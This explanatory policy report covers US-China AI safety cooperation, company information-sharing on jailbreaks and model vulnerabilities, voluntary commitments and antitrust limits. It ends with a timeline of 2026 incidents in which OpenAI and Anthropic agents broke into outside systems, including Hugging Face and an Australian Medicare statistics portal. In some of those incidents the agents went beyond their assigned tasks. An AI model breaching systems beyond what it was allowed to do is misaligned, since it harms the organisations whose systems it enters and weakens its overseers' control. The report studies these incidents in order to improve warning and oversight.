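In any exchange between the two governments, either could use what it learns to build better AI or to attack the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines this risk for AI safety research. It starts from the fact that American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI, and that rival countries have cooperated on the safety of other strategic technologies.

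The paper assesses whether a joint project might advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. It considers these risks for work on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. The risks depend far more on the specific project than on whether it is labelled "safety".

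Verification methods are ways to check claims about an AI system, such as a promise not to train a model above a certain size. The paper describes research on these methods as a suitable area for cooperation. Researchers can develop them on ordinary chips and public models, so neither side has to open a secret laboratory. Both sides also have a reason to help design them, since neither would trust a method the other had invented alone. Using the methods would be much more sensitive, because inspectors might learn about the data centre they were checking.

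**Protocols** are agreed procedures, for example for reporting an incident or recording how a test was done. The paper finds these suitable too. A procedure for writing up test results gives a rival little help in training a stronger model. Protocols also meet the immediate need for a format for incident messages.

**Infrastructure** includes shared technical systems, such as identifiers that link an AI agent to the company running it. These identifiers could help a victim trace an intruding agent to its source, which would make an incident channel faster. But each country would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in a system they both relied on.

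Evaluations carry some of the greatest risks. The paper warns that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involves information that matters for national security. Even if the questions stay secret, the results reveal what a country's best models can do. Developers can also use a good test of a skill to improve that skill in their models.

Bessent's exchange of testing practices could therefore be quite safe if officials exchange protocols, such as how to record a test's settings or decide which staff see the results, but quite dangerous if they share evaluations, such as the questions and scores from a test on biological weapons.

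The research does not remove the political objection to cooperation. Safe subjects tend to be less valuable, because a country learns most about a rival's risks from the test results the rival wants to keep secret. An official who distrusts every contact with China could accept the paper's distinctions and still conclude that a small benefit does not justify even a small risk. But that objection is weak against incident warnings, because without them one nuclear power could mistake an accident for an attack by the other.

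### The unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials discussed many of these questions before the governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western computer scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The first dialogue took place in Britain in October 2023, a month before Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks.

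In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, for developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and for independent research on verification. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025, while the official talks were suspended.

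These statements go much further than anything Trump and Xi have announced. The signatories could be bold because they did not have to enforce the red lines or persuade a parliament or a company to accept them. Their main contribution was to show that experts from both countries could agree on which dangers are most serious. A negotiator who has to define a "major risk" can start from the dangers they listed.

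Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants include former officials and military experts as well as researchers. They have compiled a glossary of AI terms, which addresses a problem that the two governments still have. If an American and a Chinese official define "autonomous" differently, they could sign the same commitment on military AI and each believe that the other had broken it.

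The influence of such meetings on governments is difficult to judge. The 2024 nuclear statement followed years of unofficial discussion of military AI, but the presidents may have had their own reasons. The clearest sign of influence is that officials and state media keep consulting the participants. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed people at the centre of the unofficial talks for its article on the November agenda. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) told readers in China about a discussion that Brookings hosted in October 2026.

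Unofficial dialogue cannot replace an incident channel. A professor who hears of a dangerous accident may call a colleague abroad, but neither can order a company to hand over its records, and both could break the law by passing on secrets. Chinese participants are also rarely as independent of their government as Western ones, so their silence on a subject may reflect official limits. The subjects they are free to discuss can therefore give some indication of what Beijing might accept.

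### Did research cooperation grow while official cooperation broke down?

The record indicates that American and Chinese researchers kept meeting when officials did not. Some supporters of scientific exchange go further and claim that cooperation between these researchers grew while official cooperation on AI policy broke down, but the record does not support that.

The dialogues in 2023 and 2024 took place while official cooperation was also growing, from the Bletchley Declaration to the nuclear statement. The two diverged only in 2025, when the scientists met in Shanghai but the governments held no known talks on AI. The official dialogue resumed in September 2026. The claim therefore fits 2025 fairly well but is a poor description of the rest of the period.

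A yearly count of joint US-China papers on AI safety, as a share of all safety papers, would be a better measure of growth in joint research than another meeting. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* confirms that researchers from the two countries work together on AI, but much of that work concerns AI in general and not its safety. China's record on the International AI Safety Report is also inconclusive, since the government stayed involved but the developer Zhipu did not review the second edition.

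Researchers also depend on governments for visas, funding and permission to share data. If relations worsen enough, a university may decide that a joint project is not worth the trouble. Research cooperation can continue through a pause in official talks, as it did in 2025, but it would probably end if there were a complete break in relations.

### How much can a two-country channel carry?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He told a panel, in remarks quoted by VOA, that China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A country in that position is unlikely to accept limits that would preserve its rival's lead.

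Chan also considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to allow talks. These views are compatible if the talks stay modest, since neither country has to slow down to report an accident. Even McGuire accepts that dialogue could help the governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University recommends that the two countries first discuss how each sees the dangers and what each can do at home to reduce them.

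The channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office. The last change of president ended the official talks, and nothing in the September agreement would prevent that from happening again. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, another Washington institute, says Congress could make trouble in the meantime through hearings and investigations, although she expects Trump's preferences to remain influential.

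An office with permanent staff would reduce this dependence, because a new president would have to close it deliberately instead of just not arranging another meeting. California offers a partial alternative. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could begin building trust and a framework for cooperation while the federal government moves more slowly. A state cannot negotiate about nuclear weapons or speak for the country in a crisis. But many leading developers are headquartered in California, and its law already requires them to report serious incidents, so it could at least share its experience of running an incident-reporting system.

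A third criticism is that China uses the talks to fight American export controls, and there is good evidence that it would like to. Chinese officials complained about the restrictions in Geneva, and the AI dialogue now takes place inside the trade talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that China urgently needs to stop the US from adding more controls. China therefore has a reason to keep Trump friendly, and AI safety talks help it do so.

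The tactic has gained China little so far. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments have kept safety talks and chip controls apart for a few weeks. That will be harder when their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If China suspends the AI dialogue in response to a new tariff or chip rule, the critics who worried about placing the dialogue under trade officials will have been right.

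Third countries have a different complaint, which is that the US-China channel does not help them. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in 2026, and a US-China channel would not have carried a warning to Australia. Governments outside the talks also have no say in which incidents count as serious, even though an accident involving American or Chinese AI could harm them first.

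Adding more countries at the start would probably make the channel slower and more cautious. Each new member government might leak a company's secrets, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree on whom to admit. They could instead publish their threshold and message format once they have them, so that Australia or Brazil could set up similar arrangements with either country. Beijing might support a wider arrangement, given Yuyuan Tantian's call for more countries to be heard and Beijing's preference for the UN. Washington would probably need persuading, given Trump's phrase "the two of us".

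## Agreements and information sharing among AI companies

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing can carry only what AI companies notice and report to their governments. Since March 2025, six American companies have had an agreement to warn each other directly about weaknesses in their models. They set this up without a multilateral forum and kept sharing information after the official US–China talks on AI lapsed.

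Developers have made wider safety promises too, some to governments and some through their own associations. All the main agreements are voluntary.

| Date | Agreement | Companies | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 at first, from several continents | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too dangerous |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI safety commitments | 17 Chinese companies | Set up safety teams and test models |
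| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Share information about serious risks |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors |
| November 2026 | Paris call for AI safety and security | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Allow some independent testing and give early warnings |

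### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of announcements. It had no other members when its director, Chris Meserole, testified before a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) describes the Forum as a non-profit with a policy against lobbying. It has the tax status of a US trade association.

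The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives three conditions for joining. A company must be able to build frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The board consists of one executive from each member, with no outside directors. Requiring a safety record makes it easier for members to trust each other with secrets, but it also keeps out careless developers, who may need members' warnings most.

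The Forum is small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, in an industry that spends hundreds of billions on data centres. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, which has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants, using money from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics can also use the test, so some of the Forum's work reaches people outside the six companies.

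### What the members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats**, such as the identity and methods of someone trying to steal a model or tamper with it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human direction.

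Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive this information, and they may use it only for nine purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these purposes, which include improving tests, strengthening safeguards and planning how to handle incidents. If Google told OpenAI that a Google model had learned to break into a certain kind of network, OpenAI could check its own models for the same ability, but it could not use the information to make a more capable product.

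That limit would be hard to enforce. Researchers cannot forget what a rival has told them, and news that another company's model has a new skill suggests that the skill is within reach. The full agreement is not public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion of safety research, notes that an outsider cannot tell how the Forum enforces the agreement, if at all. Because sharing is voluntary, a member can also stay silent about its most embarrassing failures.

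Governments do not take part in the exchange. Many developers have separate voluntary channels with the US government, including its AI safety institute, and the Forum says it is also exploring ways to share information with governments. It wants to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a specific event. It argues that companies will tell each other less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

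The argument is reasonable for near misses and early suspicions. But it also suits the members, because six companies could then discuss a serious accident without any government finding out. A law could avoid this by requiring a company to report any serious accident to the government, whether or not it had told its rivals. The company would then gain nothing by hiding the accident from them.

### What has passed through the channel

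The Frontier Model Forum has disclosed few individual cases. While it was still working on the agreement, it notified researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. In February 2026 the Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance on requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

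In May the Forum credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but it didn't describe any. It also hasn't published how many warnings members send or how long they take to arrive. The record is therefore good evidence that competitors will share technical material, but poor evidence that they would pass on an urgent warning in time.

The best-documented case concerns Chinese competitors. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" (carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, is common and often legitimate, but the three companies object when a competitor breaks their terms of service to copy a model this way. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part.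 The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* adds that Anthropic had identified the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as behind the practice.

Stopping such copying serves both public safety and the companies' commercial interests. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy once its developer releases it openly. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year. By contrast, a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in its own best-selling model would have much less to gain from telling its rivals.

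The Frontier Model Forum has since produced a common method, which outsiders can use, for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four criteria for assessors to score: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and anyone may comment on the first version until 21 December 2026.

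A shared scale of this kind might have helped in the June dispute between Anthropic and the US government over how serious a jailbreak was. A rating would not have settled whether to suspend the models, but the two sides would have had to explain their reasoning.

### The Seoul commitments as a test of company promises

A multilateral forum helped produce one important set of company promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit nine months later. Each framework was to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies joined later.

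The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, the year of the deadline, so at least eight of the 20 signatories did neither that year. The larger American developers did publish frameworks, and the EU's code of practice has since given companies another reason to do so.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model has proved much weaker than the promise to publish. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

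Anthropic's change has some logic, because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the change makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The Seoul commitments included no penalty to discourage such a change. Each company set its own thresholds, judged whether its models had crossed them and could rewrite its framework afterwards.

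Companies sometimes pause training on their own. OpenAI did so after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI was responding to an accident, whereas the Seoul commitments were supposed to make companies stop before one happened.

### From separate promises to a joint slowdown

Axios compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though all would do better by cooperating. If every laboratory slows down, they all gain time to make their models safer, but a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others. Each therefore has a reason to keep going, even if its leaders would prefer everyone to slow down.

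On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A request for the ability to slow down later is easier to support than a call for an immediate halt. The signatories also acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

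Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed some variation of Amodei's proposals within hours.

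Embedded evaluators could make a practical difference soon, because each company can admit them without its rivals' agreement. They could also make governments less dependent on developers' own tests, but only if the evaluators are allowed to share what they find. An evaluator who can report only to the company's management will do little to help a foreign government judge whether a model is dangerous.

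Coordinating the pace of AI development is much harder. The companies would have to decide what to limit, such as the size of training runs or the release of new models, and find a way to check that nobody was cheating. No company has published such terms. Their chief executives have endorsed the idea of slowing down together, but they are not known to have agreed on how much or for how long.

Three of the companies are also planning a permanent standards body. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, which came from Hassabis (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies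 first wanted federal oversight of it. They now intend to proceed without that oversight and hope to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

FINRA is effective because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it and a federal agency supervises it. Without government backing, the new body would have neither advantage. It might still write good standards, but an AI developer could ignore them or leave when they became expensive to follow.

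### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the four layers of control that they promised:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any attempt by a model to gain access it should not have;
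- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The companies did not promise to slow down, share test results with each other or warn foreign governments. The text suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six companies.

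On 3 December, administration officials met the accord's signatories and the White House announced deadlines, which appear in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have a board committee review its compliance.

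These deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. Meeting one doesn't show that an audit is good, since each company hires its own auditor and the White House has not announced a test that all companies must pass. Even so, better controls at an American laboratory would protect the many people in other countries who use its models. Their governments would benefit without taking part in negotiations, but they would have no right to see the audits.

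### Where antitrust law draws the line

Antitrust law limits what rival companies may agree with each other. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains how American authorities treated a similar problem in cybersecurity. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about cyber threats if they designed the exchange properly. That assurance did not cover sharing information about prices, output, costs or business plans.

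Applied to AI, the distinction works roughly as follows.

| What the companies do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One laboratory warns another about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models | Usually lawful |
| Several laboratories adopt a common scale for rating jailbreaks | Usually lawful if each still decides for itself how to respond |
| One laboratory pauses training on its own | Lawful |
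| Laboratories jointly ask Congress to limit training | Usually lawful |
| Laboratories tell each other when their next models will be ready | Risky, because the dates reveal business plans |
| Laboratories agree not to release a stronger model before a certain date | Most exposed to challenge, because it restricts what customers can buy |

A joint slowdown resembles a cartel that limits production, even if its members have better motives. Safety is not an automatic defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe construction. AI companies could try to persuade a court that their case is different because the danger is far greater and customers cannot judge it for themselves.

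On 18 September, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies made an illegal pact to slow down, which reduced the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Their main evidence is the public exchange that followed Amodei's essay. They also cite the employees' July statement (Huamani, 2026).

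The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. They object only to a private agreement between companies. They may struggle to prove one, since praising a rival's essay on social media does not amount to promising to delay a product. But the case gives company lawyers a strong reason to keep executives from discussing anything more specific.

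#### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Whether companies need an exemption depends largely on what they discuss. OpenAI is probably right that they can discuss jailbreaks or test methods without one, but Amodei has good reason to worry about talks that set a common pace.

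American officials have been sceptical. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could shut out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

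Critics outside the government share Ferguson's suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies using a waiver to write the rules for everyone else. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among smaller technology firms and members of Congress. The concern is greater if the companies want more than Amodei's narrow waiver, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one.

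This is a serious objection to letting the leading companies set the pace of development in private. If they agreed to stop training larger models, they would save a lot of money and keep their lead. The objection is weaker against sharing warnings, which need not exclude anyone. An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages useful cooperation, and that a coordinated pause is potentially the most valuable safety measure but also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The legal question remains open enough that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to a group of contributors in November.

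#### What governments could authorise

The quickest step would be new guidance. The Justice Department is reportedly considering an update, which could list the kinds of safety information that laboratories may exchange. Companies can also ask the department whether it would object to a planned project, through a procedure known as a business review. This suits a defined project, such as a shared database of jailbreaks.

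Guidance and review letters would not protect companies completely, because they only describe how officials intend to enforce the law. Customers can still sue, as the California plaintiffs have done. Only Congress could grant a full exemption from federal antitrust law, and it could attach conditions, such as a government observer at every meeting and an end date. European and other authorities would still apply their own competition rules to companies that operate in their markets.

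Congress could also set the limit. If a law required every developer to stop at the same point, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Smaller competitors could argue their case in public, and a laboratory could not quietly drop out. But the law would need a majority in Congress and the president's support, or enough votes to override his veto, and it would not bind developers in China.

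The administration will soon have to take a position. Ferguson is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and report within 120 days. His presence makes a broad antitrust exemption less likely. The White House accord commits its signatories to "meet regularly to establish standards", and Crowell & Moring warns that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

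### Beyond the American companies

The Paris call shows that companies from several countries can make the same safety promises without US government support. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed it in November 2026. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to give early warnings and to shut systems down when they go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed. It is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, although Anthropic and OpenAI have now made them to foreign governments as well as their own.

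In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed their own set of safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an association with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data, be more open about their models and support safety research. These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments on testing and openness but do not include a promise to hold back a model that crosses a set threshold.

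Zhipu also signed in Seoul, so at least one Chinese developer has made both sets of promises. But signing the same document does not give companies a way to exchange warnings. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese member, and no known company channel connects its members with the Chinese association.

Such a channel is unlikely. The Forum's best-known joint effort is aimed at Chinese developers, three of which Anthropic has accused of copying its models. Chinese developers would therefore have little reason to trust the Forum with information about their weaknesses. American companies would also face legal risks if they shared sensitive technical information with a Chinese competitor. Meserole has asked the US government to clarify what companies may share under export control and antitrust law, so even the current members are not sure what is allowed.

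A Chinese laboratory can still use the Forum's published scale for rating jailbreaks, just as it can use the Network's testing guide. Confidential warnings cannot be published, so an American developer that discovered an urgent danger to a Chinese company would have to contact that company directly or go through the two governments.

The gap matters most for a joint slowdown. If only American companies agreed to slow down, they would stop racing each other but would still worry that DeepSeek or Alibaba was catching up, and each would have a reason to abandon the agreement when that happened. Chinese companies could hardly join without Beijing's approval. A slowdown that covered both countries' companies would therefore need the participation of the two governments, but not of the other 191 members of the UN.

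## How word of the 2026 AI agent incidents crossed borders

In 2026, AI agents at two American developers broke into computers outside their companies during training and tests. One victim was the Australian government. These break-ins are the best available test of incident warnings because the warnings had to reach real victims, one of them on another continent. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel only in late September, after the main events.

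The table gives the dates for three incidents at OpenAI.

| Incident | Break-in | Discovery by OpenAI | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | 23 September, by the prime minister |
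| New South Wales state government | Shortly before 6 October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours (the victim was a government) | By 6 October |

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face detected the July attack through its own monitoring. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the weakness and reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

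OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in this description. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alarm flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's own systems, but staff did not at first connect it to the attack. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that their investigation had turned up. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

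OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the attack began and notified Hugging Face almost immediately. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the time from the start of the attack to the notice at roughly ten days. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

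A formal reporting channel would have saved very little of this time, since OpenAI had nothing to report until it made the connection. It might have made the connection up to three days sooner if it had asked for technical traces of the attack on 17 July and searched its own logs for them.

Both companies are American, so no government had to pass information between them. Security teams in other countries could read about the attack in Hugging Face's post as soon as American teams could. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack. The commercial models it tried first had refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights, so Hugging Face needed no agreement between governments to use it.

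The attack also led developers to look for other cases, and OpenAI began to review its earlier training and tests. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on this work, and that by early October it had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

Anthropic also searched its records. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest tests three to four months after they happened. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no breaches of Australian government websites.

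Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report helped explain the attack, but it came out on 26 August, six weeks after the attack ended and far too late to serve as a warning. By then OpenAI had known for two weeks about a June break-in at an Australian government portal, which fell outside the dates it had asked the evaluators to examine.

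### The Medicare portal and the 84 days

In June OpenAI gave an experimental model it did not intend to release a research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. After having trouble finding the figures, the model found an unauthorised way into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance system. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account, in which OpenAI says the model did not reach individual patient records.

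The delay is usually counted as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count starts from an American date and ends on an Australian one. In Australian time the break-in happened early on 19 June, which makes the delay 83 days.

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the break-in to 11 August. If that date is right, 54 of the 84 days passed before the company knew about the break-in, and it then waited another 30 days before it told anyone in the Australian government.

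OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the second delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information". The inquiry also asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his answer that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

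After a month of checking, OpenAI said in its first email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But the company's apology on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. By then, a briefing for the responsible minister had repeated the reassurance. An earlier message with a promise of corrections would probably have served Australia better, because the agency could have started its own investigation in August.

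The delay occurred despite high-level contact. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time. Company leaders can warn governments at such meetings only if someone inside the company has told them about the problem.

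#### Nine more days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email to an address that the public uses to report security weaknesses. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of documents that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request.

- **10 September, 2.42 am:** the email arrives, and nobody reads it that day.
- **11 September:** staff find it during their daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later.
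- **15 September:** the agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles cyber defence and electronic intelligence, and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

The portal stayed online for 35 days after OpenAI discovered the break-in, and for five days after the company's email. Someone with worse intentions could have found the same way in during that time. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is even roughly right, several days of internal checks is too long.

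Part of the problem was that the agency's staff classified the email as an ordinary report of a software weakness. They rated the impact as low, which was reasonable for aggregate health statistics, but the source of the break-in mattered more than the data. An AI agent had ignored the limits of its task and entered a foreign government's computer, and the specialists best placed to recognise why that mattered did not hear about it for nine days.

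Services Australia also had reasons to avoid publicity. Its chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. A victim usually wants to fix its systems before attackers learn of the weakness. But secrecy also keeps the news from other governments that run similar systems, unless someone warns them privately.

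### What the international bodies did

Australia's AI Safety Institute, a member of the Network, got the news from within its own government. On 19 September an official in the minister's office asked Services Australia whether it had involved the institute. Services Australia had not, and the official suggested doing so early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". There is no sign that another member of the Network had warned the institute earlier.

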